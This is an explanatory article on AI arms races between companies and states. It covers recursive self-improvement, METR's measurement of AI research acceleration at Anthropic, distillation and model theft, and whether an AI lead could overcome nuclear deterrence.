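# AI arms races between companies and countries: the incentives to withhold advances and to attack rivals

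## What an AI arms race is, and the argument about secrecy and attack

An AI arms race is a contest in which companies or states hurry to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) because each fears what a rival would do with a lead. Most competition over a new technology ends with several firms or countries having much the same thing, but the worry is that an AI race might end differently. If the first to reach very powerful AI could dominate everyone else, the leader would have reasons to hide its progress and use it for advantage. A rival that suspected a breakthrough would have reasons to attack before it was too late.

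### The racers in December 2026

Seven American companies build their own notable AI models, but the competition at the very front is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. In China, dozens of companies produce competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). New companies are still entering the field. The food-delivery company Meituan released its first competitive model in June 2026 and trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

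Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and Epoch counts every frontier model of that period as American. The gap is smaller in some fields. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that Z.ai's newest model, which anyone can download, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They were arguing for action against Chinese models, and the comparison came from an American developer, so the evidence comes from interested parties. Other pressures slow Chinese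 developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to computing power abroad, which a US rule of 19 November restricts.

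Governments support these companies and have some authority over them. In July 2025 President Trump wrote in the foreword to his administration's AI policy that the United States must hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The House committees found that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power sustain its leading developers through heavy losses.

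The two countries may not have the same goal. Gul thinks American companies are making long-shot attempts at human-level AI, while China cares more about practical uses and spreading the technology through its economy. If that is right, Beijing may have less reason to treat an American breakthrough as the end of the race than is assumed in the argument.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor choose one. It reports that most require performance at or above the human level, over a general range of tasks, with some autonomy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,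 sets a higher bar in *The Adolescence of Technology* with "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to use every tool available to a remote worker. Superintelligence, a higher bar still, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

A lead is the number of months by which a follower trails the leader. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are. If everyone's progress is speeding up, a steady six-month lead means a widening capability gap. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes it as the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits American export controls with protecting a substantial lead in compute.

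An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can get its way against all others and keep that position indefinitely. This requires much more than being ahead, or even being the strongest power in the world.

A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a state bombs a half-built weapons plant. A preemptive attack comes when one side believes the other is about to strike, as when it bombs aircraft that are fuelling for a raid. The argument about AI mostly concerns preventive attack. The rival need not be planning any violence, and the attacker fears what the rival's project would later make possible.

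### The argument, link by link

The case for expecting secrecy and attack runs through five claims.

1. A small lead grows. AI that can do AI research speeds up work on its own successor, which then does the research faster still. This is recursive self-improvement, and a company a few months ahead when it begins could soon be far out of reach. The link fails if scarce compute or slow experiments hold the leader back, or if followers copy each advance.

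2. A large lead gives dominance. The leader turns better AI into weapons, cyberattacks and economic strength that nobody can answer. The link fails if rivals keep some means of ruinous retaliation, nuclear weapons above all.

3. The leader therefore hides its lead and exploits it. Disclosure would help rivals to catch up and would alarm them. The link fails if the leader needs customers, investors or allies, since a company that sells its best model also shows the world roughly how good it is.

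4. Rivals cannot see how far the leader has got. A developer can use a system inside its own organisation for months before outsiders hear of it. The link fails if employees talk, if spies get in, or if the size of the data centres gives enough away.

5. A rival that suspects a breakthrough may prefer to strike now. Waiting means facing a stronger opponent, and the leader's promise to behave well once it is dominant would be hard to believe. The link fails if an attack would not work, if retaliation would cost more than subordination, or if the rival expects to catch up anyway.

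The full argument needs all of these steps, and each can fail separately. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would hold about one time in six.

That arithmetic is misleading in one respect. An attacker acts on beliefs, so the last step requires only that the attacker believe the first two claims. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the RAND collection, argues that even if AI could never enable a disarming first strike against nuclear forces, the fear that a rival was close to one could motivate preventive action. Secrecy adds to the danger, because a company that hides everything can look much the same whether or not it has made a breakthrough.

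Conversely, a real breakthrough would not provoke rivals who didn't believe in it. Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI policy, told TIME in 2025 that most people in the administration thought recursive self-improvement was overblown and unlikely. A year later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry and had been the main cause of drastically faster progress since the summer. The argument depends a good deal on how many governments now share that view, perhaps more than on whether it is correct.

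### Where the idea came from

The first and oldest link in the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", in a passage that doesn't mention rivals or a race.

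In a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings a compelling economic and military advantage. A country that forbade such an advance would therefore only ensure that someone else got it first. Vinge argued that governments would carry on even if they were terrified of the result.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how an intelligence explosion would affect a race between AI projects. He compared the time it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence with the usual gap between competing projects, which in past technological races was often between a few months and a few years. If the transition takes days or weeks, one project will probably complete it before the next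 begins, and may then be able to shut the others out. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to end up as the only one with superintelligence.

Sam Harris, a writer and neuroscientist, brought the last step in this argument to a wide audience in a 2016 talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He asked what Russia or China would do on hearing that a company in Silicon Valley was about to deploy a superintelligent AI, and suggested that rumours alone might be enough to set off a crisis. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, set out the calculation behind these stakes in its account of the talk. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would do some 20,000 years of human-level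 work in a week, and a competitor six months ahead would in effect be 500,000 years ahead. But faster thinking would not shorten the months it takes to build a factory or finish a physical experiment, so the figure is a poor guide to how much power a six-month lead would bring, though Harris's question about Russia and China does not depend on it.

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". The defence analyst Paul Scharre quoted the remark in *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and wrote that this view had become commonplace in the world's capitals. Putin did not explain how AI would give a country that power, and his remark is better evidence of what leaders were willing to say about AI than of what it can do.

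### Is "arms race" the right name?

Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there is no AI arms race. His first reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, similar to electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Its largest benefits to national power may come through productivity.

The second reason concerns military spending. Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race requires rival states' military spending to grow abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. One estimate put American defence research on AI at only $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre preferred to speak of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself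 safer leave others less safe.

Others have objected to the idea of a single race. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races, because AI is software with a wide range of uses. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country is supposed to lead in. One country may have the best model on a benchmark while another has more robots and factories. AI-driven drones also still need minerals, engineers and trained units.

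The spending figures are out of date. By 2025 five American technology companies were putting a combined hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, which TIME equated to a dozen Manhattan Projects a year. Most of that money is private and buys no weapons, so Wallace's definition still excludes it, as Scharre had foreseen. The point about general-purpose technology has weakened more, because Scharre was writing about the AI of 2021, which militaries were fitting into existing forces. Officials now believe that AGI would speed up military research and cyberattacks, and might even make it possible to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal. Rivals may fear such a technology as they would a weapon, even if most of its buyers want it for office work.

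Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, also warned that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous, as could an actual race. Developers might cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict might rise. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Scharre shares their concern about haste and gives a military example. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

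Talk of a race accompanies calls for speed in Washington. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House that the American lead was narrowing and urged it to cut regulation. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, warned that "unnecessary regulations" would let China win. It is harder to establish how much this talk causes the haste, since AI companies want lighter rules anyway.

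The best reply to all these objections is that beliefs about a race affect how people act, even if "race" is the wrong word. For example, in the same essay that urges the industry to slow down, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would allow those projects to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this claim more than he demonstrates it, and points out that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. A 2025 report by FP Analytics, which Bauschard cites, warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were nearing AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort.

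Something similar happened in a war game that TIME watched in Paris. When the American team cut off all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The designers built the rules around their own view that very powerful and dangerous AI would arrive within a few years, so the game illustrates the reasoning but doesn't test it. Still, US officials have taken the scenario seriously enough to rehearse it. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, began classified planning for the arrival of AGI, and participants in the White House Situation Room played American and Chinese moves against each other to see how the race might unfold.

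## How a small lead in AI could grow, and what shrinks it

A small lead in AI could grow because AI can do some of the work of developing better AI. How much the lead grows depends on how much AI speeds up that work and how quickly followers can copy the results.

### How AI speeds up its own development

AI research is a loop. Researchers think of a change to how they build or train a model, write code to test it, run experiments on large numbers of chips, and put whatever worked into the next model. If AI takes over one of these tasks, the loop speeds up a little. The next model arrives sooner and can take over more of the tasks, which speeds up work on the model after that.

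Full recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people. *When AI builds itself* says Anthropic has not reached that point, but describes its progress. Employees first copied short pieces of code out of chatbots. Later, coding agents edited whole files. Agents now also run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025.

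Producing eight times as much code would raise research output about 2.8 times, according to an estimate by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The estimate assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. It uses a standard formula from economics in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else, so research output grows with the square root of code output. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would be lower still if the new code is wordier than the old, and higher if AI also helps with the other half of the job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

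The possible speedup is much smaller under the stricter assumption that every experiment needs a fixed amount of human thought as well as code. If the thinking takes half the time, even instant coding would only double the pace, because the slowest step that AI can't do limits the whole process.

Compute can be that step. A lab with ten times as many ideas needs ten times as many chips to test them, unless it also gets better at choosing which to test. Time can be another, since a large training run takes weeks or months no matter how clever its designers are.

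The effect of diminishing returns is harder to judge because it depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months, each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each further improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the last. Each generation then takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The first takes 6 months, the second 4.8, the third 3.8 and so on, so any number of generations would fit within 30 months. Now suppose each improvement takes 1.8 times as much work as the last. The first three generations then take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months, and progress slows down even though the AI systems keep getting better at research. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would require the first pattern to continue for a long time, and fixed delays such as training runs would interrupt it at some point.

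### A six-month lead at ten times the speed

A leader might be six months ahead of its only rival when AI starts doing most of the leader's research, making it work ten times faster from then on. The follower reaches the same point six months later. By then, the leader has made progress that would have taken 60 months at the old pace.

The capability gap has grown tenfold, from six months of progress at the old pace to 60, but the lead in time is still six months. The follower now also works ten times faster, so it will reach the leader's present position in six months. Any speed-up, however steep, leaves the lead in time unchanged as long as the follower passes through the same stages at the same rate.

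A constant six-month lead is enough if the leader can do something decisive in three months, but not if it would need two years, because the follower would have the same capabilities long before the leader finished. The leader may have slightly longer than six months, since a rival that catches up still needs time to build a defence.

The lead grows if the follower has less compute than the leader, and shrinks if the follower can copy the leader's advances. The table shows where both stand a year after the leader crosses the threshold, assuming that research speed is proportional to compute.

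| Follower | Capability gap (months of old-pace progress) | Lead (calendar months) |
|---|---|---|
| Same compute, no copying | 60 | 6 |
| Half the compute, no copying | 90 | 9 |
| Half the compute, steals the leader's model at month six | 30 | 3 |
| Same compute, steals the leader's model at month six | 0 | 0 |

A follower with half the leader's compute falls another three months behind every six months. Stealing the leader's work closes the gap, but a thief with fewer chips immediately starts falling behind again. Export controls on chips therefore affect how fast the lead grows, while security alone only protects it from theft.

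This reasoning already influences policy thinking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives compounding as one reason the United States might acquire very powerful AI well before other countries. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but lists an intelligence explosion among the main arguments for it. According to that argument, once AI can substantially speed up AI research, AGI and a decisive strategic advantage would both be close.

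### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether the loop has begun to speed up comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff worked for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

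The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That amounts to about two years of progress in one. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

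Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent speed-up would come from that error.

METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The estimates concern tasks with clear right answers, and the benchmarks are running out of hard questions. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

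A doubling is far less than the tenfold speed-up in the example. At twice the old pace, a six-month lead equals 12 months of progress at the old pace, which matters commercially but would hardly make a company unbeatable. It matters more whether the acceleration will compound. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, considers that case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

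Some evidence points to more acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. Forecasts had also been too low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The human share of the work may be the hardest to speed up, and one year of faster progress is not enough to show which of the two patterns in the arithmetic above applies to Anthropic.

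Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

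In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. So Anthropic and an evaluator with access to its private data could disagree by months about when the company crossed such a threshold. Leads in this race are also only months long, and a rival without that access would find it even harder to tell who crossed first.

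### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China differ widely. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, while Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap "has effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford found the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026.

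The estimates disagree partly because some are in percentages and others in months, and a small percentage gap can represent a lot of time. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scores only about 5 per cent higher than GPT-5, yet OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The choice of tests also matters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 12 on which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone could argue that China has caught up by citing only those tests. The estimates in months are more useful for judging a race in which the leader needs time to use its advantage.

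The newest of those estimates compare proprietary models with open-weight models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can download and run them. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports how long ago a proprietary model on public sale first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its files came out on 4 November.

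Epoch AI's own comparison supports this. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in May that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up from three in their October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI put the average capability gap over the same months at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month lag can correspond to more than eight months of one company's progress because frontier scores rise in jumps, with pauses in between.

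Three to seven months is therefore a fair estimate of the Chinese lag in public models. These figures don't cover private models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and METR's data on unreleased models strengthened its case that Anthropic was accelerating. If the leaders now use their best systems internally for longer than before, the true lag is longer than the public one.

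### How followers catch up

The easiest way for followers to catch up is to read what leaders publish. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Even an announcement without details helps followers, because they learn that an approach works and stop using chips on the alternatives. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that models improve greatly if they reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, an open model of the same kind, 130 days later by Raschka's measure, and published its method. A leader that sells its best model also gives rivals a tool for their own research, so they get some of the same speed-up.

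Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later its models led the public rankings. Such moves probably do more to keep American companies level with one another than to help Chinese ones, since far fewer senior researchers move between leading American and Chinese laboratories.

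Distillation means training a model on a large number of a rival model's answers. It transfers skills that the rival spent heavily to develop, at a fraction of the cost, and doesn't require the rival's papers or staff. But the copier learns only what the answers reveal, and it stays behind the model it copies. It also can't distil a model it can't access, such as one the rival uses only internally.

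American companies have made distillation a political issue. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House select committee on China that month. Outsiders can't easily check how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models, because the accusers hold the account records. The accusers would also gain from restrictions on cheaper competitors.

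Z.ai has had delays since American companies became better at blocking distillation, which suggests that copying their models had helped it somewhat. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists this crackdown and export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Both pressures increased at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any slowdown each caused.

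Stealing the model files would be a much bigger step. A trained model is a long list of numbers, so anyone who copies the list has the model. Kimi K3, one of the largest models whose size is public, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, which would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each. Model files have leaked before. Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it on a public forum. Unlike distillation, theft could also reach models that a company had never released. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies, and its own researchers or the stolen model's help to produce the next generation.

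### Does the winner take all among companies?

The lead in AI has changed hands repeatedly since 2023, which suggests that small leads don't compound quickly. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. On Epoch AI's index, Google took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and kept it for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3. The two companies then exchanged the lead on that index four more times before the middle of March 2026. Anthropic's models were then the first to reach new levels in June and September on the separate index that Raschka uses, and Claude Fable 5.2 was in first place there in December.

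In April 2026 the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 160 on Epoch's index, and the margins of error overlapped. The frontier had been advancing by 14 points a year, so the four companies were within about four months of one another.

A company could still win through revenue even if no company wins through technology alone. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the compute to build still better models. In the spring of 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. He expected Anthropic to take most of the revenue among the frontier companies he tracked, which did not include Google's Gemini business. In December, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two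 months, though OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. OpenAI was the first company to build a large business in the field, and it has lost share to Anthropic. That counts against a permanent advantage for whoever starts first, but a company that kept growing tenfold a year could still end up with most of the market.

The leading companies also make the same discoveries at nearly the same time. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Since the late 1970s, mathematicians had been trying to settle whether certain quantities that are easy to define, such as a sum over all the ways of pairing the rows and columns of a table of numbers, need an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications to calculate. Because the two companies solved such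 an old problem within hours of each other, it is unlikely that either was far ahead.

Release dates don't reliably show when each company got its result, however. One company may have had its proof for weeks and published only when it learned that the other was about to. Public rankings have a similar weakness because they cover only the models companies release. They show that no company has kept a long lead in those models, during a period when AI was only beginning to speed up research. If the speed-up is industry-wide, as Amodei believes, the leading American companies may cross any threshold within months of each other. With a tenfold speed-up, those months would still give the first company a lead equal to several years of progress at the old pace.

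## Whether an AI lead would let one state dominate others

Even a lead in AI worth years of ordinary progress would not by itself give one country power over another. To dominate its rivals, a state would have to turn its lead into an advantage they could neither match nor resist, and do so before they caught up. It could try to do this by developing new weapons, removing a rival's nuclear deterrent, or achieving explosive economic growth.

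New weapons or cyberattacks might let the state leading in AI defeat a rival's armed forces or shut down its power grid. They would have to be far better than the rival's defences, and the leading state would have to develop enough of them while it was still ahead. The rival would also have to be unable to retaliate in any way the leading state feared.

To remove a rival's nuclear deterrent, its most feared means of hitting back, the state leading in AI would have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, stop anyone from ordering their use, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. It would also need to be confident beforehand that its method would work.

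Explosive growth might make the leader so rich that other countries depended on it or could not afford to compete. To dominate them this way, the leader would have to keep the sources of that growth to itself for years and use its wealth to make even countries with nuclear weapons obey.

A state that leads in AI might use economic growth to pay for new weapons, and use those weapons to threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent. But neither wealth nor better drones would give it control over a country that could still destroy its cities, so most of the debate is about whether nuclear deterrence would survive.

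### The case for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series Situational Awareness, that a lead in superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

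The Gulf War is good evidence that much better weapons win battles, but weak evidence about how fast a country can acquire them, because the coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and its government survived the war.

Aschenbrenner believes the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year.

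*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might gain this advantage with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, or with a new generation of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome its adversaries' nuclear weapons too, and their fate would depend on what it wanted. The paper also argues that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can turn money into labour by buying chips, and the number of chips it owns may come to matter more than the size of its population.

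Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND are more cautious. In February 2025 they listed five hard problems that AGI could create for national security. AGI could give the first country to develop it a decisive "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power more gradually, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act as a threat in its own right, or make relations between states less stable. Only the first two would help one state dominate others. Mitre presented this work to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), and asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand. Such a company could upset the balance between cyberattack and defence. This scenario is a reason for governments to prepare for a sudden advantage, but it doesn't establish how long the advantage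 would last or what a country could force others to do with it.

### What a secure second strike does

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. A nuclear attack on such a state is suicidal, however many weapons the attacker has. States protect their weapons by hiding them, moving them and keeping several kinds. The United States has bombers, as well as missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines.

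The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that neither AGI nor superintelligence will undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He considers these weapons revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion.

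Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the result. Better AI could make a country much stronger without making it more willing to risk nuclear war.

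An attacker could prevent a second strike by destroying its rival's weapons, cutting the links between the rival's leaders and those weapons, or intercepting the missiles. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) examines whether AI would make any of these possible and concludes that deterrence will probably hold.

### Finding and destroying every weapon

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Sam Winter-Levy told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through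 narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But it never became good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

Truck-mounted missiles look more vulnerable, since searching huge numbers of images for a known vehicle is the kind of work AI does well. Even a rough location would help an attacker, who would then have a smaller area to cover and need fewer warheads.

The threatened country has cheap ways to respond, many of which need no advanced AI. It can hang nets over roads, build dummy launchers, and move the real ones faster and at night. At sea, it can play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers or keep its submarines close to home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, out of reach of an enemy's navy.

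A commander can also choose a launcher's routes by tossing a coin in private. No AI, however intelligent, could predict the result without information about the toss. A rival could still spot the launcher, so it has to stay hidden once it has moved.

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on, Edward Geist of RAND makes the stronger claim that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any physically possible computer. Such results usually rule out a method that solves every version of a problem perfectly, but an attacker needs only a good solution to one version. However, a disarming strike leaves little room for approximation. Winter-Levy thinks the problem is very hard but isn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

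Geist also expects AI to make deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would fill an enemy's sensors with convincing falsehoods and so help deterrence survive. This seems at least as plausible as the idea that AI will make everything visible, because a defender only has to create enough doubt to make an attacker hesitate.

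### Why the strike must work almost perfectly

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, two warheads survive. The chance that at least one survives is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99^200), and the chance that five or more survive is about 5 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 200, the chance of missing each warhead could be no higher than about one in 20,000.

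If the attacker also had missile defences that could shoot down nine in ten of the surviving warheads, the chance that nothing got through would rise to 82 per cent, which still leaves almost a one in five chance of losing a city.

In practice the failures would not be independent, because each submarine carries many warheads. Complete success would therefore be more likely, but many more warheads would survive if the attack fell short. If the 200 warheads were on ten submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, two warheads would still survive on average. But the chance of complete success would rise to 90 per cent, and in the remaining 10 per cent of cases at least 20 warheads would survive.

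Errors can also have a shared cause. If there is a one in ten chance that the rival has fooled the attacker's tracking system, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however accurate the system seems. The attacker would have no good way to estimate the chance that it had been fooled.

A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and Fearon argues that nobody can rehearse it against the real target. A state can test parts of it, for instance by checking whether its sensors find its own submarines, but it cannot test them against tricks that the rival is saving for a war. Trying out malware on a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of an attack. AI could produce better simulations, but they would rest on what the attacker knew. A president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because a computer system never before used for this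 purpose predicted that the strike would work.

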